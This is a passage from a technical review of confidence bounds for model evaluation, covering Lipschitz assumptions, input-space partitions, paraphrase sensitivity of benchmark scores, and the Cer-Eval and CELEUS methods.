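$$n_k = \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2 \times 0.05^2} = 200\ln(40K)$$

inputs.

| Dimensions | Cells | Inputs per cell | Total inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,337 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,936 | 774,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2,535 | 20 million |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 6,729 | 70,000 trillion |

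The union bound causes little of this growth. From one dimension to ten, it raises the number of inputs per cell only fivefold, while the number of cells grows by a factor of 500 billion.

Using cells of another shape wouldn't reduce the number needed. Any set with a sup-norm diameter of 0.05 fits inside a cube with sides of 0.05, which has a volume of $0.05^d$, so filling the unit cube takes at least $20^d$ such sets. Sutherland (2025), in *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, uses a similar comparison of volumes to prove that covering a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ takes between $(R/\eta)^d$ and $(3R/\eta)^d$ balls of radius $\eta$. Sutherland covers a set of possible models instead of inputs, but the geometry is the same.

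The equal split of the error is best only in two dimensions. If we ignore the logarithm, the cell diameter should take a share $d/(d+2)$ of the total error, which is a third in one dimension and five-sixths in ten. In ten dimensions this means 12 cells along each axis and about 3,000 trillion inputs, which is 22 times fewer than with the equal split but still far too many to test.

To see how the error falls as the sample grows, spread $n$ inputs evenly over cells with sides of length $h$. Each cell gets $nh^d$ of them. If $c$ stands for $\ln(2K/\delta)/2$, which changes slowly, the total error is

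$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{nh^d}} + Lh.$$

The first term grows as $h$ shrinks and the second falls. Setting them equal comes within a constant factor of the best choice, and gives

$$h = \left(\frac{c}{L^2 n}\right)^{1/(d+2)}, \qquad \text{error} = 2L^{d/(d+2)}\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^{1/(d+2)}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, the error therefore shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Halving the error requires 8 times as many inputs in one dimension, 16 times in two and 4,096 times in ten. Halving the error of an overall average requires four times as many inputs in any dimension. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) obtains the same exponent for the best spacing of tests when certifying a controller over a region of states.

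No other method can improve the exponent without a stronger assumption. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) derives this for pass/fail outcomes from a theorem that Charles Stone published in 1982. The problem is hard because, as *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) explains, the function might alternate between high and low values in neighbouring regions, and an evaluator has to sample every region to find out whether the value there is high or low. The same paper shows that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data near the input in question, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, inputs that lie along a curve in a space with a thousand coordinates have the same exponent as one-dimensional inputs.

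Benchmarks are far too small for this bound unless the dimension is very low. If the 14,042 questions of MMLU were spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, halving every side would give 1,024 cells with about 14 questions each. With $L = 1$, the half-width for a single input would be 112 points on a 100-point scale, with 62 points from sampling and 50 from the Lipschitz correction.

### Finding a value for L

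The dimension calculation assumed $L = 1$. In practice somebody has to justify a value, which is difficult for the most common kind of score. If the model is deterministic and every answer is right or wrong, $m(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so two inputs with different scores must be at least $1/L$ apart. In the unit cube, we can move between any two inputs in steps shorter than $1/L$, so the score would have to be the same everywhere. Text is discrete, so a finite $L$ is possible, but it may be too large to use. If distance is the number of changed words and a single changed word turns a right answer into a wrong one, $L$ is at least 1, and the correction is at least 100 points for any cell with two different inputs.

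Test results can give a lower limit on $L$. Suppose two inputs are 0.1 apart, and repeated runs show with simultaneous confidence that $m$ is at least 0.8 at one and at most 0.5 at the other. Then $L$ is at least 3. No finite number of tests gives an upper limit, because $m$ could always have a sharp spike or drop between the tested inputs. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, makes this point about computer simulations and instead constructs a lower confidence limit, which is the smallest constant for which some Lipschitz function fits the observed averages well enough. Keslin proves that this limit approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows, and suggests using it as an estimate. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) analyses another estimator that converges to the true constant but does not give an upper limit at any finite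 sample size.

*Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) estimates $L$ by extrapolating beyond the observed slopes. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a largest possible value, to the slopes between sampled pairs and takes the fitted maximum as $L$. This is a reasonable estimate if the steepest slopes follow such a distribution, but it can be too low if the sample missed a small steep region.

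The size of the correction depends heavily on how the Lipschitz constant is estimated, as measurements on language models show. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) slightly perturbed 100 prompts and compared the change in the value of the model's continuations with the change in its next-token probabilities. A straight line fitted to all the points had a slope of 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual slopes was 1.5. For a cell with a diameter of 0.05 on this scale, a slope of 0.04 gives a correction of 0.2 points, while a slope of 1.5 gives 7.5. The paper takes these results as support for its smoothness assumption, and they do suggest that typical slopes are small. But a guarantee has to cover the steepest slope, and one in twenty of those measured was above 1.5.

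A neural network's weights give an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the network's own outputs. The simplest method, described in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. The product is usually far too large to be useful. For example, if each of thirty layers can at most double a difference, the limit is about a billion.

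Some researchers therefore design networks to have a small known constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this work, gives the resulting guarantee. If the network's constant is $L$ and its output for the leading class exceeds its output for the runner-up by $M$, the predicted class can't change within a distance of $M/(L\sqrt{2})$ from the input. With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.5, that distance is 0.35. If the right answer also stays the same over that distance, so does the pass/fail score. According to the review, a large lead implies nothing about robustness without a known constant.

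Applying a Lipschitz condition to text requires a measure of distance between texts. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) recommends the Levenshtein distance, which counts the characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It also describes text classifiers built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under this distance. An evaluator testing somebody else's language model has no such constant. The Levenshtein distance is also a poor measure of how much questions differ in difficulty. Changing one digit can make an easy sum hard, and completely rewriting a question may leave its difficulty unchanged.

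### How far rewording moves scores

Rewording a question tests the Lipschitz assumption fairly directly. The meaning and the right answer stay the same, so the two versions should be close under any distance based on meaning. If they are 0.05 apart and a deterministic model gets only one of them right, $L$ is at least 20, and a cell just large enough to contain both has a correction of at least 100 points.

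This happens often. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, using deterministic decoding so that only the wording varied. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points. But on up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. Changes in meaning can explain only part of this, because people checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning.

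In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. On average, the share of problems a model solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as published, 99.2% in at least one wording and 38.2% in every wording.

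These extremes depend heavily on the number of rewordings. If each of 20 rewordings independently turned only 4.4% of Phi-4's right answers wrong, the share of problems it solved in every wording would fall from 93.4% to about 38%. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked them and graded the answers. When Thakur and colleagues changed which models did these jobs, the average share of problems where a right answer turned wrong in at least one wording fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%. They did not compare the models' judgments with people's. Even 34% rules out a useful $L$ for a bound on one particular wording.

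Average scores are much steadier, but rewording the questions can still change them. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found that replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.72 points on average across 23 models, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. Some of the synonyms probably changed the meaning as well as the wording. In one example, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities", which removes the technical term the question is about.

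In other tests, the average barely changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits, found that one type of edit left each model's accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge almost unchanged but altered around fifty answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas, such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first, and detected no reliable change in how often four models prioritised the living subject. The paper adds that this result doesn't extend to arbitrary rewording.

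An evaluator can use this steadiness by treating the wording as part of the randomness. If $x$ is a question and $m(x)$ is the model's average score over the ways people might phrase it, $m(x)$ can fall between 0 and 1, which makes a modest $L$ more plausible. Averaging over wordings also changes the quantity being estimated. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wordings and 89.7% on average over the wordings that Faghih and colleagues tested. The evaluator doesn't need $L$ to estimate how a new mix of wordings affects the overall average, because they can draw a random sample from the new mix and apply Hoeffding's inequality to it.

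### Small cells for classifiers, and what replaced them

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divided the input space into small cells to estimate how often a classifier would be wrong in use. They applied the smoothness assumption to the correct labels instead of the model. They assumed that inputs with different correct labels are at least some distance $2r$ apart, which is the pass/fail condition from above with $2r$ in place of $1/L$. A small enough cell therefore has a single correct label. They then sampled points inside each cell, counted how often the classifier disagreed with the cell's label, and weighted each cell's error rate by its estimated mass.

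Zhao and colleagues take their main example from a Siemens Mobility challenge in which a classifier labels points in a unit square. They estimated $r$ at 0.004 and used 250 × 250 cells. The method gave a 97.5% upper confidence limit of 0.49% on the error rate, although the classifier's error on test data was 1.8%. On a second synthetic dataset, the limit was 0.83% and the test error was 8.0%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to a point rarely change its label. But their method assumes that the data are a random sample from actual use. If so, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same error rate, and gaps this large suggest that another assumption fails. The most likely one is that the correct label in a cell with no data is the one the classifier assigns most often there. This counts a classifier as right even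 if it is wrong throughout the cell. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong if the classifier performs very badly in some regions of the input space.

The upper limits may also be too low, because they match the paper's formula only if the results column labelled as variances actually contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the first limit should be 0.88%.

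For images, Zhao and colleagues could not examine every cell, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. They compressed the images to 8 dimensions for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 16 for the photographs of CIFAR-10, and tested only the most probable cells. At 6.7 seconds per cell, the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 took about 43 hours of computation. The estimated error rates were 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues gave no variances for these estimates, so the estimates have no confidence limits. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the same cells in a wider safety argument.

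Later work on language models replaced the tiny geometric cells with broad task categories. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates reliability at several levels, such as all tasks, coding tasks and Python tasks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the approach to systems of several models. It groups inputs by features that predict difficulty, treats inputs within a group as interchangeable, and allows for uncertainty about how often each group occurs.

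With such groups, the evaluator doesn't need a distance or $L$, but learns nothing about how inputs within a group differ. The overall figure still depends on the mix of groups, sometimes heavily. For example, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites GPT-4o scores of 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading-comprehension tests.

### Certificates from covering the input space

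Several papers from 2026 return to geometric coverings, this time to bound the worst case over a whole space of inputs. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, study models that grade each step of a piece of reasoning. They search for edits that make a correct solution wrong and yet raise its grade. The size of that rise is the loss. Suppose an audit shows a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ at every edit in a finite set, and every possible edit is within a distance $r$ of one in the set. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, then

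$$\text{worst loss} \le \varepsilon + Lr.$$

The distance $r$ is the covering radius. The formula has no sampling term, because the loss at an audited edit is a known number. A covering therefore needs far fewer tests than estimating an unknown average in every cell. In the unit cube with $L = 1$, a grid of $5^d$ tested points has a covering radius of 0.1. This grid requires 25 tests in two dimensions and about 10 million in ten.

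Shihab and Afrin also prove that the fraction of cells an audit has covered can't bound the worst case by itself, since the worst loss may be in an uncovered cell. They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells, in which covering a cell almost eliminates its loss. With 96% of the cells covered, the worst remaining loss was 62% of the original maximum, and with only one cell left uncovered it was 15%.

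Their search on real grading models used a grid of five kinds of edit and five sizes, and they warn that such a grid does not cover the space of written reasoning. Two edits in the same cell can have very different meanings, and the grid may omit some kinds of edit. A valid distance would have to account for both the underlying problem and the type of edit. Their search also gives only a lower bound on the worst loss in each cell, but the certificate requires an upper bound.

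When the evaluator has to estimate the average loss at each tested point, the bound again needs a sampling term. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, bound a model's expected loss over a continuous range of user preferences by testing $M$ of them. Their bound is the sum of the largest sample mean, $L$ times the covering radius, and Hoeffding's simultaneous half-width for $M$ averages. They assume a loss between 0 and 1 but train with the negative logarithm of a probability, which they would have to clip or rescale for the bound to apply.

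Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, shows what can go wrong when the world isn't smooth. In the study, a language model writes the code for a simulator that a planning program uses to choose actions. An acceptance test compares the simulator with reality on random runs. If the simulator and reality are both $L$-Lipschitz and differ by $\eta$ at some point, they must differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance of $(\eta - \varepsilon)/(2L)$. An error of a given size therefore can't be confined to an arbitrarily small region, so random tests have a fair chance of finding it.

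One of the simulators describes a cart on a track with a wall, and the language model may leave the wall out. Aguilar Martín's certificate rules out an undetected error of the wall's size for any pair with $L$ up to 5.77. But a cart stops instantly when it hits a wall, so the true behaviour has no finite $L$ and the certificate doesn't apply. If each random run has a 1% chance of reaching the wall, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs all miss it. The planner then drives the cart into the wall in every episode, because the simulator omits the wall and predicts a large reward beyond it. The region that the acceptance test covers well contains only 1.9% of the points the planner queries.

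Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, avoid high dimensions by reducing each question to two numbers. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds, and the two numbers are the average probability they give to their leading answer and that answer's lead over the runner-up. To decide whether to trust the answer, the system finds the $k$ earlier questions with the most similar numbers and calculates the share that the models answered correctly. It subtracts a Hoeffding term and a correction for differences between neighbours from this share, and acts on the answer only if the result is high enough. Otherwise it refers the question to a person.

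Here $m$ is the chance of a right answer among all questions with the same two numbers. It can vary smoothly even though each answer is either right or wrong. But two questions with the same numbers may differ in difficulty, so the authors add an allowance of 2 points, which they assume is large enough. To estimate $L$, they fit a smooth curve to part of the data and measure how much the curve varies over the relevant distance. They don't use the slopes between pairs of right and wrong answers, because those slopes grow without limit as the pairs get closer. They state that the guarantee is conditional on these choices.

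Even in two dimensions the sampling term is large. The system considers 128, 256 or 512 neighbours, and with 512 the Hoeffding term is 7.6 points. If all 512 answers were right and the correction for differences between neighbours were zero, the lower limit would be 92.4%. After the paper's allowances of 3 points for statistical failure and 2 for differences between questions, the system can act only if the user accepts a wrong-action rate of at least about 12.6%. On ARC-Challenge the models are wrong only about 5% of the time when they answer everything, so this guarantee adds little there. It is more informative on harder tests such as the reasoning benchmark MuSR, where they are wrong about 34% of the time. The correction for differences between neighbours matters less, because doubling it reduced the share of questions the system answered by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

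## Choosing the partition, and what happens when the scores choose it

The bounds on cells hold for any partition that the evaluator fixes in advance. A partition is much more useful if the model's scores within each cell are similar, because an interval that uses the variance can then be narrow. If the evaluator uses the scores themselves to choose the partition, for example by grouping together the inputs that the model got right, the interval becomes very narrow but is wrong much more often than its stated failure probability.

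### Subjects, difficulty levels and embeddings

Subject labels are the simplest choice. The benchmark's creators have usually assigned them before anyone tests the model, and readers know what a bound for chemistry refers to. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, similarly groups its questions by capability. Its developers first test 5% of each group to estimate how much a model's scores vary there, then decide how many more questions the group needs.

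Subjects often explain little of the variance, because most contain both easy and hard questions. If a model scores 70% overall and its subject averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, differences between subjects account for only 0.01 of the total variance of 0.21.

Grouping by difficulty usually explains more, but the evaluator needs a measure of difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses each question's average score across all the models in the study, and sorts the questions into ten groups with k-means, which clusters similar values. It does this to correct for a set of rewritten prompts that may contain too many easy questions. For a confidence bound, the evaluator should leave the model under test out of the average. With five models, a model's right answer raises a question's average by 20 points, so its successes tend to end up in the easier groups.

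Clustering inputs by their embeddings requires no labels or earlier results. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. However, questions with similar meanings can differ greatly in difficulty. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) compared several ways of grouping search queries. Topic clusters from BERTopic, which groups texts by their embeddings, reduced the variance most. Pinterest nevertheless chose its own classifier of users' interests, which was easier to fit into its existing systems.

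### Why the scores can't choose the cells

The evaluator must fix the partition without looking at the scores that go into the bound. As examples of valid groupings, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* lists task tags, ranges of prompt length, and embedding clusters that the evaluator learned without the final test results and then froze. The evaluator can also use scores from an earlier test on different inputs to choose the partition.

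The rule is necessary because Hoeffding's inequality requires the scores in cell $k$ to be independent draws with expected value $R_k$. If an input is in the cell because the model got it right, its score is not a random draw from the cell.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and gets 50 of 100 test questions right. The evaluator puts the 50 questions it got right in cell A and the 50 it got wrong in cell B. Every untested question goes into the cell of the test question it most resembles. If resemblance is unrelated to whether the model answers correctly, the expected score on new questions is 50% in both cells. But the sample means are 100% and 0%, and the sample variance in each cell is zero, while the true variance is 0.25.

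Even the exact binomial interval fails here. At $\delta/2$ per cell, it runs from 91.6% to 100% in cell A and from 0% to 8.4% in cell B. Both intervals miss the true values, as they would in practically every repetition of the test. If the evaluator weights the cells by their shares of the test questions and averages the limits, the interval for the overall score runs from 45.8% to 54.2%. The valid interval, from 39.8% to 60.2%, is more than twice as wide. Over repeated tests, the narrow interval would miss the true score about 37% of the time.

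A sample variance of zero can also occur when the evaluator fixed the partition properly. In the money-laundering study, Nitarach and colleagues found that some groups of sampled transactions contained only positive predictions, although the detector might have treated the unsampled ones differently. They therefore computed intervals that don't rely on the estimated variance, and allowed a failure probability of 0.05/15 for each of three groups in each of five runs. Such an interval is valid when all the scores in a cell agree by chance, but not when the evaluator built the cell by grouping scores that agree.

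### Learning the partition on separate data

An evaluator who wants to learn the partition from scores can split the sample, using the scores in one half to choose the cells and only those in the other half to compute the bound. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, call this "honest" estimation and use it to find groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals keep their coverage after such a split, however informally the analyst explored the first half.

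In the example with the 50% model, the evaluator could use 50 questions to build cells A and B and the other 50 to test them. About half of the new answers in each cell would be right, so the useless partition would do no harm, except that the split leaves only 50 questions for computing the bound.

*Discovering Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) notes that splitting the sample reduces precision because fewer observations go into the estimate. With 2,000 inputs in 20 equal cells, halving the sample increases the simultaneous half-width for each cell from 18.3 to 25.9 points. Small cells are also more likely to be empty. A cell with 0.1% of the mass has a 37% chance of containing none of 1,000 inputs, compared with 13.5% for 2,000 inputs.

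For the overall average, using half the scores to choose the partition and half to estimate is worthwhile only if the partition removes more than half of the variance. In the earlier example, easy and hard inputs have expected scores of 0.98 and 0.10. If the evaluator finds these two groups using 1,000 scores and knows their masses, a stratified estimate from the other 1,000 has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 points for a plain average of all 2,000. If the expected scores were 0.75 and 0.65, the standard error would be about 40% larger with the split than with the plain average.

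The two parts of the split don't have to be equal. Using 10% of the scores to learn the partition widens the final interval by only about 5%, although the partition will be cruder. The review also describes methods that use all of the data and correct for the selection, but each selection rule needs its own derivation, and the intervals are sometimes infinitely wide.

If the evaluator only wants to choose among a few partitions, a union bound widens the intervals less than splitting the data does. Three candidate partitions of 20 cells each have 60 possible cells, so the evaluator allows each cell a failure probability of $\delta/60$. With 100 inputs per cell, the half-width is 19.7 points, compared with 18.3 for a single partition, and the evaluator can choose any of the three after seeing the scores.

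When the target is the score on a single new input, a Lipschitz condition is needed however the cells are learned. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, also learns a partition on half of the data and computes intervals on the rest. Barber proves a limit that applies to any method whose 95% intervals for the model's chance of success on an input are valid under all distributions. If no particular input has positive probability and the model has a 50% chance of success on every input, the intervals must be at least 95 percentage points wide on average, however large the sample.

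### Cer-Eval: the theory for a fixed partition

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, use a partition to reduce the number of test questions. Their method scores questions one at a time and stops when the half-width reaches a target $\epsilon$. They define test sample complexity as the smallest $n$ for which some method can, with probability at least $1-\delta$, stop before scoring $n$ inputs without ever reporting a false interval. If the scores can be anything between 0 and 1, this number is, up to a constant factor,

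$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that one method achieves this number and that no method can do substantially better for all models and tasks when $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. Hoeffding's sample size also grows with $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$. The extra term comes from checking the interval after every question, and it grows very slowly, from 1.1 at a half-width of 5 points to 1.5 at 1 point.

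A method can beat this limit only if the model's scores have some helpful structure. Wang and colleagues call a partition benign if every cell contains enough of the data for its variance $v_k$:

$$\frac{N_k}{N} \ge \ln(K+1)\,\max\left(v_k,\ \epsilon^{2/3}\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $N_k$ is the number of its inputs in cell $k$. Their theorem states that with a benign partition, the fraction of the general sample size that the evaluator still needs is, again up to a constant,

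$$\ln(K+1)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(v_k,\ \epsilon^{2/3}\right).$$

Their example is a dataset with $K$ equally common difficulty levels, in which the losses at each level are spread evenly over their own slice of the range from 0 to 1. The fraction is then proportional to $\ln(K+1)/K$, so going from two levels to four reduces it by about a quarter. Pass/fail scores are always 0 or 1, so their variance is low only in cells where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

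The condition also rules out fine partitions. The term $\epsilon^{2/3}$ allows for error in estimating the variances, and it equals 0.046 at a target of 1 point. Since the smallest of $K$ cells contains at most $1/K$ of the data, a benign partition can have at most nine cells at that target. MMLU's 57 subjects could form a benign partition only at a target below 0.03 points.

### Cer-Eval: the algorithm and its savings

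The theorem assumes the evaluator already has a benign partition. In practice nobody does, so the algorithm builds one from the scores and rebuilds it after every new score.

After scoring an initial batch, the algorithm repeats one cycle. It divides the dataset into cells and computes a radius, meaning a half-width, for each:

$$\eta_k^2 = \frac{1}{n_k}\left[\ln\frac{16K}{\delta} + 2\ln(1 + \log n_k)\right], \qquad \epsilon_k = 2\eta_k\left(\frac{\eta_k}{3} + \sqrt{\hat v_k + \eta_k + \eta_k^2}\right).$$

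Here $n_k$ is the number of scored inputs in the cell and $\hat v_k$ is their sample variance. As in the empirical Bernstein bound, the radius is smaller when the sample variance is smaller. The algorithm averages the radii, weighting each cell by its share of the dataset, and stops if the average is at most the target. Otherwise it scores another input from the cell where one more score would reduce the average radius most.

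The algorithm partitions the inputs with a nearest-neighbour rule. It labels the scored inputs by their losses and takes a random subset of them. It then gives every input in the dataset the label of the input in that subset with the most similar embedding. With pass/fail scores, this produces one cell for inputs labelled right and one for inputs labelled wrong.

Every input in the subset is its own nearest neighbour, so it always goes into the cell that matches its own score. Suppose the model is right half of the time, the embeddings are unrelated to its success, and the subset contains half of the scored inputs. The model will then be right on about 75% of the scored inputs in the "right" cell, compared with 50% of the unscored ones. The sample variance will be 0.19 instead of 0.25, and a larger subset would make it even smaller. The algorithm also tries several partitions and keeps the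 one with the smallest average radius, which favours partitions whose average radius is small by chance.

Wang and colleagues measured the savings relative to scoring the whole dataset. Their reference half-width is Hoeffding's one-sided margin for the full dataset, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. For MMLU, this is 1.0 point. At 1.5 times the reference half-width, Cer-Eval needed 30% to 40% fewer questions to evaluate GPT-4o on MMLU and on the mathematics benchmark MATH. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's text wins against a reference model's, it needed about 10% fewer. At the reference half-width, the saving on MMLU and MATH was 5% to 10%. Replacing the embeddings from BERT, an older language model, with OpenAI's made little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the nearest-neighbour rule extracts too little information from any of the embeddings.

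These savings are hard to reconcile with the printed formula for the radius. In one simulation with 5,000 inputs, Wang and colleagues report a saving of nearly 60% at a target of 2 points, which leaves about 2,000 scores. Even if all 2,000 were identical and in a single cell, the formula would give a radius of 4.5 points. The experiments therefore appear to have used a smaller radius, which the proof doesn't cover.

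None of the intervals missed, but Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment only 20 times. After 20 trials without a miss, the exact 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 13.9%, so these results can't confirm a rate of at most 5%.

Because $R$ is unknown on the real benchmarks, they also counted an interval as correct if it contained the model's average over the full dataset. This test is much easier to pass than one that requires the interval to contain $R$. After an evaluator has scored a random 65% of MMLU, the standard deviation of the difference between the sample mean and the full average is at most 0.3 points, so an interval that extends 1.5 points either side would almost never miss the full average.

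### A test with uninformative embeddings

*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested Cer-Eval in a simulation where the true average was known. Zhaorun Chen and Bo Li co-wrote both this paper and the Cer-Eval paper. Each simulated input belonged to a hidden group, and the groups' failure rates were evenly spaced from 10% to 90%, so a good partition could have reduced the variance considerably. But the embeddings were independent of both the groups and the scores, so any pattern that the nearest-neighbour rule found among the scored inputs was a coincidence.

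Zhou and colleagues simulated 50 batches of 1,000 evaluations and stopped each evaluation when the interval's total width reached 5 points. Cer-Eval's intervals excluded the true average 16.1% of the time, which is above the allowed 5%. The intervals from three versions of Zhou and colleagues' own method and from a standard betting method excluded it between 2.1% and 3.0% of the time.

They designed this setting to expose the problem, so 16.1% is not an estimate of how often Cer-Eval fails on real benchmarks. When embeddings predict the scores well, the cells for right and wrong answers really differ, and the error should be smaller. Zhou and colleagues also stress that the result doesn't contradict Cer-Eval's theorem, which covers only fixed partitions. But a fixed partition based on the same useless embeddings would have kept the interval valid without narrowing it. An evaluator usually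 can't tell beforehand how well embeddings will predict a new model's scores, so we should not treat Cer-Eval's 95% as a guarantee.

### CELEUS: letting past scores choose the next input

CELEUS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, lets earlier scores influence which input the evaluator scores next, but it doesn't use cells. The evaluator starts with a fixed pool of $N$ inputs and a guess at the model's loss on each one. These surrogate scores can come from a smaller model or from the tested model's own uncertainty. At each step, the evaluator assigns every unscored input a probability $q$ of being next, draws one, and finds its true loss. The evaluator then computes

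$$\hat S = \frac{\text{known losses} + \text{guesses for the rest}}{N} + \frac{\text{true loss} - \text{guess}}{N q},$$

where the known losses are those from earlier steps, and the last term refers to the input just drawn.

Suppose the pool has four unscored answers and only the first is wrong, so the average loss is 0.25. The guesses are 0.5 for the first answer and 0.1 for each of the others, which gives an average of 0.2. The evaluator draws the first answer with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. Drawing the first gives $\hat S = 0.2 + 0.5/1.6 = 0.5125$, and drawing any other gives $\hat S = 0.2 - 0.1/0.8 = 0.075$. The expected value of $\hat S$ is $0.4 \times 0.5125 + 0.6 \times 0.075 = 0.25$, which equals the average loss.

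The expected value of $\hat S$ is correct for any guesses and any positive probabilities, because dividing by $q$ compensates for drawing some inputs more often than others. Bad guesses only make $\hat S$ noisier. The evaluator may therefore base $q$ on all the scores so far, as long as they set it before the draw. A betting method, or e-process, then turns the successive values of $\hat S$ into an interval that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops.

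The noise is smallest when $q$ is proportional to the error in each guess. The evaluator doesn't know these errors. For pass/fail scores, Zhou and colleagues estimate them from the tested model's uncertainty and from whether a smaller model gives the same answer. They also set a minimum for $q$, since dividing by a tiny probability would produce huge values of $\hat S$.

The table gives the median number of labels needed for a total width of 5 points, across six pairs of models. The SST-2 task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the AG News task is to classify news articles by topic.

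| Benchmark | Pool | Standard betting, uniform draws | CELEUS with zero guesses, uniform draws | Full CELEUS | Saving from full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

More than half of the reduction in labels on each benchmark remains without any surrogate or weighted sampling. Adding both reduces the number of labels by a further 18% on SST-2, 37% on MMLU and 30% on AG News. Full CELEUS needed 16% to 37% fewer labels than Cer-Eval on MMLU, but this comparison used only three random seeds per pair.

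Zhou and colleagues also scored the toxicity of text that a model wrote in response to 99,442 prompts. CELEUS needed 529 scores, compared with 745.5 for standard betting. They chose the minimum sampling probability after trying five settings on the same prompts and seeds, and acknowledge that this may favour CELEUS.

CELEUS saves labels but not model runs, because the tested model has to answer every question in the pool before the method can choose the sampling probabilities. On MMLU that means 115,700 answers, 14 times as many as standard betting would need. The method therefore suits evaluations in which people grade the answers and grading costs much more than generating them. If the answers and guesses already exist, Zhou and colleagues find that the savings in labels outweigh the extra computation once a label costs more than one to three milliseconds of computing time.

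*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another source of information for the same purpose, earlier models' answers to the same questions. Its intervals remain valid when the decision to stop depends on the data. It also notes that, in general, no single rule for choosing the next question is best against every candidate average.

### From the pool to the population

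The betting interval in CELEUS covers the average loss over the pool. To cover $R$, Zhou and colleagues assume that the pool is an independent random sample from $D$ and that the model was fixed before the draw. They spend half of the failure probability on the betting interval and half on Hoeffding's inequality for the whole pool, which adds

$$\Delta_N = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.025)}{2N}}$$

to each side. This correction depends on the size of the pool and not on the number of labels, so scoring more inputs from the same pool doesn't shrink it.

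| Pool size | Correction on each side | Width left for the betting interval, if the total is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.6 points | None |
| 2,500 | 3.0 points | None |
| 14,042 | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 115,700 | 0.4 points | 4.1 points |

The correction barely matters for the pool of 115,700 questions, which is about eight times the size of MMLU's test set because Zhou and colleagues used every available MMLU question. With a pool of 500 questions, the correction alone makes the interval 13.2 points wide, so the interval can't be as narrow as 5 points even if the evaluator scores every question. A 5-point interval requires a pool of at least 3,506 inputs, and at that size the evaluator would have to score all of them.

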